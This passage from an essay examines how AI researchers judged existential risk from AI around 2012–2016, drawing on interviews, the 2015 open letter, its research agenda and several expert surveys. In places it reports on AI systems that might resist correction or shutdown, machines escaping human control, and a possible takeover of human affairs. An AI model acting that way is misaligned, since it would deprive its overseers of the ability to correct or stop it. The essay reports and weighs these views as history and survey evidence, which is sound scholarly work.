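| Shane Legg | Theory of intelligent agents; co-founder of DeepMind | Superintelligence would bring near-absolute power, and early preparation might avert disaster | June 2008 |
| Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founders of DeepMind | Safety and ethics need serious thought, but human-level AI is not around the corner | Early 2014, in the terms of DeepMind's sale |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural networks | An intelligence explosion may come within decades, and self-improving machines with different goals will compete | 2012 |
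| Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning | Human-level AI may well come in our lifetimes, and we will not control it | January 2015 |
| Stuart Russell | General AI; co-author of the standard textbook | Capable machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems" | May 2014 |
| David McAllester | Machine learning, automated reasoning, planning | Machines that design better machines would be "incredibly dangerous" | 2008–09 |
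| Murray Shanahan | Robotics and logic | The singularity is both an existential threat and an opportunity | 2015 |
| Marcus Hutter | Theory of intelligent agents | This century may see a technological explosion that deserves the name singularity | 2012 |
| Steve Omohundro | Formerly machine vision; by 2015 ran a think tank on safe AI | Advanced AI systems will tend to develop the same few drives, some of them dangerous | 2007 |
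| Andrew Davison | Robot vision | Superhuman AI may be 20 to 30 years away | 2006, by his own account |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics | Robots will surpass people by 2050 and inherit the future | 1999 |

Five of the ten living researchers on Alexander's list held their views before 2012. The dates are upper limits, since the researchers may have worried long before they said so. Russell's date is probably too late, because by 2010 his textbook already included the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The example illustrates a badly chosen objective, but it is not a warning about humanity.

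Legg's case is the clearest. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and gives a program *ℓ* bits long a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so shorter programs count for more. It discards the programs that contradict its experience and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the rest. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power, so Legg was asking how the best possible agent would behave and what its arrival would mean, rather than reacting to anything a machine had done. His thesis came four years before a deep network won the ImageNet contest.

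Legg was more specific in a 2011 interview, soon after he co-founded DeepMind, which NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes as very candid. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, and ranked AI first among the risks of the century, ahead of an engineered germ. Asked how likely it was that humanity would die out within about a year of human-level AI, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. Although he thought the danger so serious, he shared a version of Ng's practical objection, doubting that anyone could yet do much about it. He said that abstract analysis of such a system's safety would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of how the system would work.

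Davison's reasons were different again. He had read Kurzweil's book on the singularity, which he found sensational but compelling. He had also been impressed by progress in his own field that came from cheaper computers and from Bayesian methods, which update the probabilities of different hypotheses as data arrive. Technical results can evidently influence an expert, but the ones that influenced Davison did not come from deep learning.

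McAllester told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable saying "we are ninety-nine per cent certain that we are safe for fifty years", because it felt like hubris. This is a weak claim, since someone who put the chance of disaster at only 2% could agree with it. McAllester also expected the early stages of general AI to be safe, and to let researchers test ways of making later machines friendly. He and George of Vicarious both expected the public to see the technology coming, but McAllester drew the more worried conclusion.

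### The founders of DeepMind

DeepMind's Atari result was one of the most discussed of the period, and the company's founders acted on safety before any of the famous warnings. When Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, they required that nobody use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer to achieving AI. Hawking's article in The Independent appeared some months later, so the founders can't have been following him. Legg, at least, had not needed the Atari result to be convinced of the risk.

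A condition in a sale is better evidence than a remark to a journalist, because the founders risked putting off a buyer, but it does not show what each of them feared. In a joint essay, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, said they had argued for years that safety and ethics deserved serious thought. They also said that human-level AI was not close and would take a generation of talented researchers, which would leave the field some time to deal with the ethical questions. A generation is usually longer than the thirteen years that remained until 2028, the year by which Legg gave human-level AI even odds, so the essay may be a compromise among its three writers.

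Suleyman did not share Legg's emphasis. In June 2015, according to Business Insider's *Google*, he called existential risk "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and described AI as a powerful tool that people control and direct, like a washing machine or a tractor. In September 2023 he was still calling the subject a "completely bonkers distraction" (Confino, 2023, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*). Alexander's entry on Legg mentioned that Hassabis and Suleyman had signed the open letter and insisted on the ethics board. Suleyman did both, but that doesn't mean he feared extinction.

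### Did the results change anyone's mind?

Researchers who were already worried before 2012 weren't reacting to deep learning, but the rise in concern around 2014 could still have come from others who became worried because of its results. Legg himself predicted something like this in 2011, when he said that the serious study of AI risk would stay on the fringe until progress led people to take more seriously the idea of human-level AI in their lifetimes.

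Russell's testimony supports him. He wrote that senior researchers who had never publicly shown any concern were now "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". This is hearsay from a committed advocate, who named nobody. But interviews with Ng and LeCun could not have revealed such a shift, since by Russell's account the people concerned were keeping quiet. *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, an article about Russell, describes the same shift across the field as a whole, where slow progress had made the old worries seem far-fetched and recent breakthroughs brought new ones.

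Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, explained to Khatchadourian how a result could have this effect. If the brain is a million separate evolved tricks, he said, then human-level AI is very far away, because researchers have few of them. If it runs on, say, 23 general mechanisms, human-level AI may be close. Computer vision had turned out not to need a million tricks. Mitchell no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge, although he said nobody knew how to put the pieces together. He was treating a capability result as evidence about how much is missing, which Ng and LeCun thought was a lot.

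Two meetings, about six years apart, come closest to a comparison of the field before and after deep learning. In 2008–09 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, organised a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met at Asilomar in California, and McAllester led the long-term group. Khatchadourian reports that most participants were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, recalled the mood as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." Horvitz told an interviewer that expecting an automated receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he thought the stakes were high enough to justify some work, even if the chance was small.

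The mood had changed by the second meeting, held in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015 (Future of Life Institute, *The Future of AI*, 2015, a guide to the participants). *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015), a report from the conference, describes Musk discussing an intelligence explosion on stage before an audience that included Bostrom and Legg. It quotes one person as saying that computer vision and speech recognition were starting to work, "and that's making it more urgent to look at this issue". NextDraft, a daily news digest, highlighted that line in *Ai Yai Yai*.

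Deep learning may not by itself explain the difference between the Asilomar and Puerto Rico meetings, though Khatchadourian comes close to saying it does. Bostrom's book and the warnings by Hawking and Musk also appeared between the two meetings. A professional association convened the first, and an organisation devoted to existential risk convened the second. The two groups' written conclusions hardly differed. Despite its scepticism, the Asilomar panel had already agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and the researchers at Puerto Rico asked for much the same thing.

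### The open letter of January 2015

FLI released an open letter on 11 January with more than 70 signatures, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The first half of the short letter is mostly about how well AI research was going and how much good it might do, including an end to disease and poverty. The signatories then asked for more research to keep AI systems "robust and beneficial" as they grow more capable, so that the systems do what people intend. They called this research important and timely, and said there were concrete directions that people could pursue at once.

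The letter contains nothing about extinction, superintelligence or machines that escape control, and its strongest word for what might go wrong is "pitfalls". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) called it "rather modest", but Statt (2015) reported it for CNET under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* objected that the letter was "not ominous at all" and accused journalists of misreporting it.

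The more alarming material is in a separate research agenda, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out in full. Its first part covers lost jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, near-term questions that few researchers would have found strange. It also divides the work of making AI reliable into four parts.

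- Verification asks whether engineers built the system correctly, so that it provably meets its formal requirements.
- Validity asks whether those requirements were the right ones. The robot vacuum cleaner meets its requirement perfectly and is useless.
- Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong once it is running.

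The second part applies the same four headings to machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. It restates Bostrom's argument about instrumental aims in engineering terms. Russell and colleagues proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction or being switched off. They also proposed studying simple systems that show such behaviour, and building test beds. Ng said he could not see how to do experiments of this kind.

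They argued that the chance of success at human-level AI need not be high to justify all this, just as a homeowner does not need to expect a fire to buy insurance. Given the record of such predictions, they thought few people would claim with great confidence that the chance was negligible. They were even more cautious about the intelligence explosion, and largely quoted the Asilomar report and a Stanford study that listed loss of control as a subject for investigation. They also vigorously rejected the label "anti-AI", which some people had applied to the agenda.

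### What a signature shows

The letter's wording allowed Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni to sign beside Musk and Hawking. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the letter's own page, lists all six among the prominent signatories. Signing didn't require anyone to accept a date for human-level AI or agree that it was likely to be dangerous, so Etzioni could sign and still mock the fear of intelligent machines. LeCun wanted precautions and guidelines, which was more than the letter asked for.

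Nearly 7,000 people, including filmmakers and health-care workers, had signed the letter by the end of the year, according to the editor's note in AI Magazine's reprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The early signatories printed there include Tomaso Poggio, who remained unimpressed by Google's captions, but not Ng. He may have refused, signed later, or not been asked in time.

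A rough calculation suggests that signing the letter was only weak evidence that a researcher feared a catastrophe. Suppose that a quarter of prominent researchers feared one, and that 90% of those would sign, compared with 60% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the text was mild enough to make them plausible. A signature would then raise the probability that a given researcher feared a catastrophe from 25% to 33%, so most signatories would not be alarmed.

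A signature is much stronger evidence on a narrower point. Everyone who signed the letter agreed that useful research could begin at once, which Ng denied a few weeks later. They also agreed that progress in AI research made the work timely. The signatories as a group therefore accepted that progress as at least a reason to pay attention, but their signatures are far from showing that it frightened them.

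### Hinton at the Royal Society

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades. His group at the University of Toronto, which included Ilya Sutskever, built the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. By 2015 he also worked for Google. That year he gave the keynote at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London, where Khatchadourian found him talking with Bostrom afterwards.

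Hinton said he did not expect human-level AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether he meant that it would not be a cause for good. Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. "I could give you the usual arguments," said Hinton. "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Khatchadourian likened this to Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb, that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it.

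Until then, Hinton had spoken only of people misusing AI. When Khatchadourian asked whether anyone could control an AI, Hinton compared it to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but otherwise less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones, which is close to Bostrom's own fear. Hinton looked as if he might say more, but a colleague interrupted.

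In 2015 Hinton expected a bad outcome and carried on with his work, but a journalist counting public statements would probably have put him among the unworried. He had signed a mild letter, thought human-level AI was at least 55 years away, and was not campaigning. Earlier in the day, Bostrom had complained to the same meeting that people either thought the problem was hopeless or thought it would solve itself, and that neither camp saw any need to make an effort. The two camps can be hard to tell apart from the outside. We know which one Hinton was in only because a reporter happened to be standing nearby, so the silence of other leading researchers is weak evidence that they were calm.

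Hinton thought human-level AI was 55 years off, so he had little reason to treat the matter as urgent, even though he expected a bad outcome. He was one of the people most responsible for the deep-learning results, yet he did not conclude from them that the danger was near.

### The founders of OpenAI

Sutskever, who had also signed the open letter, left Google at the end of 2015 to become research director of OpenAI, a new non-profit company. He and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, announced OpenAI on 11 December (OpenAI 2015). They wrote that the possible benefits of human-level AI were hard to fathom, and that the harm it might do "if built or used incorrectly" was just as hard to imagine. They did not mention extinction, and they gave no date for human-level AI, saying that AI's surprising history made one hard to predict. They wanted there to be a leading research institution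 that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests when human-level AI came within reach.

The phrase "built or used incorrectly" covers both malfunction and misuse. The founders' remedy addressed misuse more, since they wanted to spread AI "as broadly and evenly" as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence about spreading AI the next day with the ending "as is possible safely", but on OpenAI's page it now ends with "as possible".

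Sutskever and Brockman's announcement is the clearest example from the period of deep-learning insiders reasoning from the new results to a possible danger. They described how deep learning had begun to set records in one field after another, expected researchers to keep whittling away at the limits of their systems, and said that "in the extreme case" this would lead to human performance on virtually every intellectual task. But the announcement was also meant to attract researchers, and it coincided with the field's biggest technical conference, so they had reason to sound measured. They also had reason to mention the danger at all, because Musk was co-chair and one of the donors. Bengio was an adviser, and a month later he told Knight that the machines of the time were dumb.

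## Were the public dismissals typical of the field?

The 2015 articles that reported AI researchers' views of the danger relied on very few researchers. Sofge concluded in Popular Science that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, after interviewing four people, two of whom ran the same start-up. Naam's article for Marginal Revolution also used four: Etzioni, Ng, Michael Littman of Brown University, and LeCun, whose words came from Sofge's interviews. The Libertarian Republic also carried Naam's piece. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) quoted Littman as saying that dread predictions of computers turning on us were "simply not realistic".

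On Slate Star Codex, Alexander called the researchers in these stories "cherry-picked". Sofge had chosen them for their work, not their opinions, but even a choice made in good faith can produce an unusual group. Anyone looking for leading deep-learning researchers will tend to find those who run large laboratories and answer reporters' questions, and later writers reuse their quotations because they are easy to find. Coverage of the worried side was also narrow, and according to an earlier Popular Science article, shrill headlines kept quoting the same two people from outside the field, Musk and Hawking.

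Even if Sofge had chosen interviewees at random, four calm answers would be weak evidence about the field. If a quarter of all researchers feared a catastrophe, four chosen at random would all be calm about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). If half of them feared one, that would happen about 6% of the time. Sofge's interviews are therefore some evidence that most researchers were not frightened, but almost no evidence against a large minority being frightened.

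Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel, wrote in undated slides published by the Future of Life Institute that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this". This was an insider's impression, and finding out how many researchers held each view required a large survey.

### The survey of 2016

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, worked with four colleagues to send a survey to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in machine learning. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted, or 21%, responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Not all of them worked on deep learning, but they belonged to the branch of AI that had produced the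 new results.

Grace (2017) recalled in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that the survey invitation mentioned only "progress in the field" and offered money, so nobody could refuse because they found talk of superintelligence silly. People saw the questions about extinction only after they started the survey, and three quarters of those who agreed to take part reached the main one. Each person received a random selection of the questions to keep the survey to about 12 minutes.

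For the main question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance, and 5% for extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. (These add up to only 80% because each is the middle answer for its own category.)

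Another question quoted Russell's argument about the variables that a system's objective leaves out, along with a version of Bostrom's point about instrumental aims. Respondents judged whether the passage pointed at an important problem and how valuable it was to work on that problem at the time, compared with other problems in AI.

| Is it an important problem? | Share | Is it valuable to work on it now? | Share |
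|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | Much less than other problems | 22% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | Less | 41% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | As much as other problems | 28% |
| Yes, important | 34% | More | 7% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more | 1.4% |

Seventy percent of respondents accepted that Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought other work should come first. A third rated the problem harder than other problems in AI and only about a quarter rated it easier, so its apparent ease does not explain why most put other work first.

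Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, read the answers as broad support for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". This is fair for the premises, although the passage from Russell never mentions extinction, and someone could agree with all of it while expecting nothing worse than expensive accidents. It is too generous for the conclusions, because the people who warned about AI wanted researchers to start early, and almost two thirds of the respondents leaned against doing so.

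They were friendlier to safety research in general. Asked how much society should prioritise it, 48% said more than at present and 12% said less (the paper's own table has 47% and 11%). But the question defined safety research broadly. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) reproduces the full wording, which gives four examples: making algorithms easier for people to interpret, formal verification, policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, and research on long-term existential risks. A respondent who cared only about interpretability and dismissed existential risk could honestly have answered "more".

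Many respondents also doubted the argument for an intelligence explosion. In the version they read, if AI did nearly all research and development, progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Half gave it a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct, and 29% gave it more than 60%.

Most respondents had noticed their field speeding up, with 67% saying that progress had been faster in the second half of their career and 10% saying it had been faster in the first. The median career was six years, so the comparison is roughly between 2010–13 and 2013–16. These researchers had watched deep learning take over, and they still put Russell's problem behind others.

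One more result supports Ng and LeCun. Grace (2017) asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and most of the 118 people who answered said largely. Of the 74 who explained their answer, 13 said that worried people underestimated how far away general AI was at the present rate of progress, 10 that they overestimated what current systems could do, and 9 that they underestimated how far those systems were from handling open-ended tasks. Grace suspected that these were three versions of the same view. Only 6 mentioned the idea that AI would be human-like or sentient, which had been Ng's first complaint.

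Grace pointed out that "people's concerns" covered everything from Russell's mathematics to newspaper stories about killer robots, so nobody can tell whose concerns the respondents had in mind. She conceded that if machine-learning researchers thought she had misjudged the state of the art, they were probably right, and that general AI was probably further off than she had supposed. But she also suspected that researchers misunderstood people like her, because they tend to assume that nobody worries about something decades before it is likely to happen, and so conclude that anyone who is worried must expect it soon.

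### How a 5% risk can go with calm

The median of 5% for an outcome like human extinction is conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving, and most respondents thought that would take a long time. This partly explains why the field seemed so relaxed in public despite that figure. When AI Impacts asked people to name years, the median answers were a 10% chance within 15 years and a 50% chance within 40. If the risk is the same whenever the machines arrive, a researcher with exactly the median views would put the chance that they arrive within 15 years and turn out extremely badly at 10% of 5%, or one in 200. Over 40 years it would be one in 40. The same researcher gives 45% to good outcomes and 15% to bad ones, and could truthfully tell a reporter that he was optimistic.

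The words people use in interviews also don't correspond neatly to numbers. LeCun had called an AI uprising "very unlikely" and still wanted precautions. Someone who privately gave a probability of 5% could have said the same.

The 5% may also be unreliable. A third of the respondents said they had thought only a little, or very little, about when high-level machine intelligence would be developed. Respondents had to fill in five boxes, one marked "extremely bad", with numbers adding up to 100. Someone who feels that disaster is unlikely has to turn that feeling into a number, and 5 is a natural choice. Grace thought the result deserved special note but allowed that it could be "misuse of small probabilities or something". If so, the true level of concern could be lower or higher than 5%.

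In a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, gave a less flattering explanation. He compared the respondents to people who agree that the poor need food more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries because nobody else gives everything away and doing so would look weird. He estimated that about 14% of experts believed that AI might come soon, become superintelligent and be hostile, yet only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field. He got the 14% by multiplying the shares for the three beliefs (50%, 40% and 70%) as though they were independent, and he admitted that he had no individual answers to check this against.

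Alexander was also wrong to think that 50% of the experts saw at least a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years. The 10% date he used comes from an average of everyone's forecasts, and a minority with very early dates can make that average earlier. Among respondents who named years, the median date for a 10% chance was 15 years away. Among those who named probabilities, the median chance within ten years was 1%. His comparison with charity may still hold for some people, but a simpler reading for most of them is that they accepted the problem and thought it could wait.

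Some people who expected the worst may also have seen no point in speaking up. Grace noted that a person who assigns a high probability to an extremely bad outcome may still not support safety research, because they may think the situation is hopeless. Hinton had said at the Royal Society that he was among those who saw it as hopeless.

### How far to trust the survey

Nearly four times as many people ignored the invitation as accepted it, and Grace said she did not know what the people who ignored it thought. Their views may have differed from those of the people who replied, and hiding the topic makes this less of a problem but can't remove it. Suppose that only 24% of the people who never replied wanted more safety research, compared with 48% of those who did. The share for everyone contacted would then be 29%. Nothing suggests that the gap was so large, but no data rule it out.

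Grace and colleagues looked up public information on a random sample of 399 non-respondents and called their differences from respondents small. But non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. The survey therefore reached somewhat fewer prominent, experienced researchers like LeCun and Ng than a representative sample would have.

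That would distort the results only if eminent researchers thought differently, and they apparently did not differ on dates. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence. The regression does not rule out a moderate link, since a researcher one standard deviation higher in (log) citations might have expected it anywhere from about 30% sooner to 17% later. Forecasts differed far more by where respondents had studied as undergraduates, with a combined forecast of 30 years for those from Asia and 74 for those from North America. The paper does not break down the answers on risk in a similar way, so famous researchers could have been less worried about the danger than obscure ones who expected the same dates.

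Small changes in wording shifted the forecasts by decades. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but a 50% chance that they could do every job only within 122 years, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Answers also depended on whether people were asked for a date or a probability. Those asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found the gap between tasks and jobs again in 2022 and 2023. Grace's team did not vary the wording of the risk questions in 2016, but if phrasing could shift respondents' dates by 77 years, a different question about extinction might well have produced a median of 1% or 10%.

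The survey's timing is also a problem. It opened in May 2016, two months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and one of its questions mentions them both. By then researchers had also had more than a year to absorb the open letter, Bostrom's book and the argument in the press. If these events made people more worried, researchers in early 2015 were less worried than the survey suggests. An earlier poll, taken before the warnings, helps with this problem.

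### Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012–13

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 of about 550 people invited responded. The survey asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", an easier standard than the one Grace later used. As in Grace's 2016 survey, respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% probability among five outcomes. The outcome figures are means.

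| Group | Answers | Year for a 50% chance (median) | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |

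Müller and Bostrom reported in their summary that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. More than two thirds of the answers behind that figure came from people who had attended conferences the two had organised or hosted. The conferences on general intelligence attracted people who wanted AI research to return to that goal. The figure was 21% among the most-cited authors and 19% among the Greek researchers.

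The letter to the most-cited authors said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, which gave sceptics a reason to ignore it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether sceptics had been less likely to reply, Müller and Bostrom personally pressed 28 people who had not responded, and three then did. The two of these who belonged to the most-cited group expected human-level machines earlier than their peers did. The check therefore gave no evidence that the non-respondents were more sceptical, but three people are too few to settle the question.

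Both before and after the public warnings, technical researchers who answered polls gave catastrophe a chance of several per cent, which makes it unlikely that the field as a whole thought the idea absurd in early 2015. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander compared the 8% from the most-cited authors with the 5% from 2016 and found the two sets of results pretty much the same. However, the 8% is a mean and the 5% is a median, and a few very worried people can raise a mean a good deal without moving the median. The 8% also comes from only 29 people, who were senior authors chosen from the whole of AI. The two polls therefore can't show whether researchers became more or less worried between 2013 and 2016.

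Researchers disagreed about the risk from AI long before deep learning. Müller and Bostrom recount that in 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

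### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni distrusted Bostrom's numbers and gathered his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), he quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

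Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline that said experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He regarded 25 years as the limit of the foreseeable future, so he combined the last two groups and counted 92.5% on his side.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who had worked on Grace's survey, and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll himself, so Etzioni's reasoning would count one of the best-known advocates of AI safety as someone who saw no danger. They added that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

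They were right about this, and the two polls do not conflict. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050 and a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years. Anyone with those views would have had to choose "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form.

Russell and Dafoe were less careful with the evidence for their own side. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That group had 29 people, and an "on balance bad" outcome could include mass unemployment without a catastrophe. The group's mean estimate for existential catastrophe alone was 8%.

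The dispute over polls rested on a disagreement about what a distant date implies. Etzioni thought experts could not be said to believe in a danger more than 25 years off. Dafoe and Russell compared the danger to climate change, where the distance of the worst effects is no reason to ignore them. But Etzioni told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more. In a response of 2 November 2016, he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied.

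Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive could not have settled the matter anyway, since some of the most worried people expected it later than the field did. Two advocates of safety research wrote for the World Economic Forum in December 2014 that they both expected it later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted safety research to start because they thought it would take several decades.

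All three polls came from people with a stake in the answer. Bostrom was writing a book about the danger, and Etzioni was campaigning against the fear of it. Grace's survey had support from Bostrom's institute and from the organisation behind the open letter. Hers is still the best of the three because it had the largest sample, a neutrally worded invitation, and separate questions about dates, danger and priorities.

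### Were the people closest to the results the least alarmed?

Most of Ng and LeCun's colleagues agreed with them that AI risk was not urgent. Only 5% of the researchers in Grace's survey placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field, and about 8% thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other things. Most of those asked also agreed with the two men that public concern rested largely on misunderstandings.

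The public dismissals were not typical of the field if readers took them to mean that the problem was imaginary. Only 11% of respondents said it was, and those who wanted more safety research outnumbered those who wanted less by four to one. LeCun's full position, that the risk was remote but people should design precautions, was close to the middle of the field, but the version in the headlines was not. Ng's view was further from the middle. He had talked of hundreds or thousands of years, whereas the median respondent who named a year for machines becoming better than people at every task gave a 90% chance of it happening within a century. Respondents who were asked about jobs instead gave a median of 200 years for the same 90% chance, so some researchers shared Ng's timescale, but they were mostly people who had been asked the question that yields the latest dates.

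The polls are poor evidence that AI researchers were the "least alarmed", because none of them put the same questions to the general public, or to the businesspeople and physicists who issued the warnings. The closest comparison available is between the groups Müller and Bostrom polled. The two conference audiences put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% and 24%, and the two groups of established AI researchers put it at 6% and 8%. This fits the idea that people who build ordinary AI systems worry less than people who gather to discuss the future of AI. However, someone who already finds superintelligence plausible is more likely to attend such a conference, and most of the audience at the general-intelligence meetings did technical work themselves.

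Nobody measured how closely respondents worked with deep learning itself, either. Grace's respondents worked on machine learning, and the published results do not separate those who trained deep networks from those who worked on other methods. The branch of AI made little difference to the forecast dates, at least. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite, found that the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2065 among roboticists, 2061 among AI experts generally, and 2057 among machine-learning researchers, who were closest to the new results.

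## How did the researchers' forecasts and views fare after 2015?

Between 2015 and late 2026, AI advanced faster than most of the calm researchers had expected, and in mathematics faster than almost anyone had. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became publicly alarmed, while Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who saw the same advances, did not.

### The forecasts of 2014 and 2015

Tomaso Poggio's forecast is the easiest to check. In October 2014 he said it would take at least twenty years of research before a machine could describe an image, and Google announced its image captions a month later. Poggio could fairly reply that those captions fell well short of human ones, but his forecast was also wrong by a stricter standard. In March 2023, more than eleven years before his twenty were up, OpenAI presented GPT-4, a model that could answer detailed questions about a photograph and explain why it was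 funny.

Hinton said in 2015 that human-level AI would come "no sooner than 2070". That forecast can't be confirmed before 2070, though events could prove it wrong sooner. They had not strictly done so by late 2026, since robots could not do much of the physical work that people do, but Hinton had abandoned the forecast in 2023. He expected faster progress in radiology, saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades well-known predictions, marks that one as missed.

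Ng's "hundreds or thousands of years" referred to AI turning evil, and he said at the time that he didn't know. Just before that, he claimed that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". We can test this claim at least for language, where he drew his evidence from machine translation. Large language models, networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, have since transformed language processing. They did need a new idea, the transformer, which is the network design they rely on and which researchers at Google published in 2017. But that took two years, and training still worked by shifting parameters slightly to reduce an error.

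Ng had also thought that learning from labelled examples was too narrow, and that learning without labels was rudimentary. Next-word prediction got around this problem because the text itself supplies the labels. If a text contains the sentence "The whale surfaced near the ship", the network receives the first five words and has to predict the sixth. It still learns to map an input to an output, as Ng said such systems do. By 2018, Hinton was impressed. Fortune (2026), in an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, quotes a lecture in which he said that a system works much better with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" built in, because it acquires plenty by itself. Ng was right that people learn differently, since language models read far more than any person could, but he was wrong to assume that such a wasteful method could not achieve much.

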